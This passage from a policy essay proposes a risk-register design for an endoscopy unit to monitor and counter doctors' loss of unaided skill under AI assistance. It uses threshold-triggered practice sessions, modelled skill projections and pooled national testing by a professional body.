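Fixed rules therefore suit minor, reversible responses to a stable measure, such as extra practice for doctors. More disruptive responses, such as limiting AI across a profession, call for more judgement. Bank regulators already combine rules and judgement by publishing the capital buffer that their rule implies and explaining any departure from it. A health body could do the same, with a deadline for the explanation so that it couldn't delay a decision by staying silent.

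### A combined design for the endoscopy unit

The endoscopy unit could use a threshold, a skill model and a sliding response together. Its register row might look like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk description | The software fails while the doctors' unaided index is below 78, and they miss polyps they would once have found |
| Indicator | A yearly test of every doctor with the software off |
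| Baseline | 90, the result on the day of adoption, which stays on file |
| Set response | Extra weekly sessions without the software: 2 × (88 − index) / 8, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 2 |
| Control indicator | Monthly count of unaided sessions |
| Owner | Clinical lead, who must explain any departure from the set response in writing within a month |
| Reported to | The professional body for endoscopists |

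The next table shows how this would work in the earlier model of the unit's skill, assuming that the test is exact and the new schedule starts immediately.

| Years since adoption | Index with one unaided session a week | Index with the set response | Unaided sessions a week after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 83.7 | 84.1 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 81.2 | 82.9 | 2.3 |
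| 4 | 79.0 | 82.3 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 77.1 | 82.1 | 2.5 |

With the set response, the index levels off at about 82 instead of falling below 78. If every change to the schedule took a year to arrange, the lowest yearly result would be about 81. A false alarm would be tolerable, since a result 4 points too low would add at most one unaided session a week for each doctor until the next test.

However, the model may be wrong. Under Caosun and Aral's equation, skill would fall towards 60 even with the maximum of three unaided sessions a week. The row therefore needs a further step. If two consecutive results are below 80, doctors switch to searching every patient unaided before they see the software's marks.

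The professional body can detect declines that are too small for a single hospital to detect. Suppose each hospital's yearly result has a standard error of 4 points. The change from one year to the next then has a standard error of about 5.7 points, so a hospital can't tell a 3-point fall from chance. If the errors are independent, the average of 400 hospitals has a standard error of only 0.2 points, and the yearly change in that average has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so the body could detect even a 1-point fall in the average.

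Pooling doesn't remove errors that all the hospitals share. If they all use the same recorded examinations and one year's set is unusually hard, doctors' skill will seem to fall at every hospital. The body should repeat some recordings every year without telling doctors which ones. When it changes the test, it should run the old and new versions side by side for a year. The Census Bureau's new question shows why this overlap is worth paying for.

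Pooled results also help identify the cause. If the average fell by 3 points at hospitals with the software and by 1 point at those without it, the software could plausibly explain the 2-point difference. The evidence would be stronger if hospitals adopted the software at different times and skill began to fall after each adoption.

If the professional body controls certification, it could respond to a general decline by requiring a minimum number of unaided examinations for certification. It couldn't make hospitals choose different suppliers or plan for a national outage, so the health department would need its own row, "the supplier's system fails everywhere while average skill is below 82", with a named official as owner. Every year, the professional body would send that official the figure for average skill, the number of hospitals that use each supplier, and the results of a joint drill.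 The official would then have to publish a plan or a reason for not having one.
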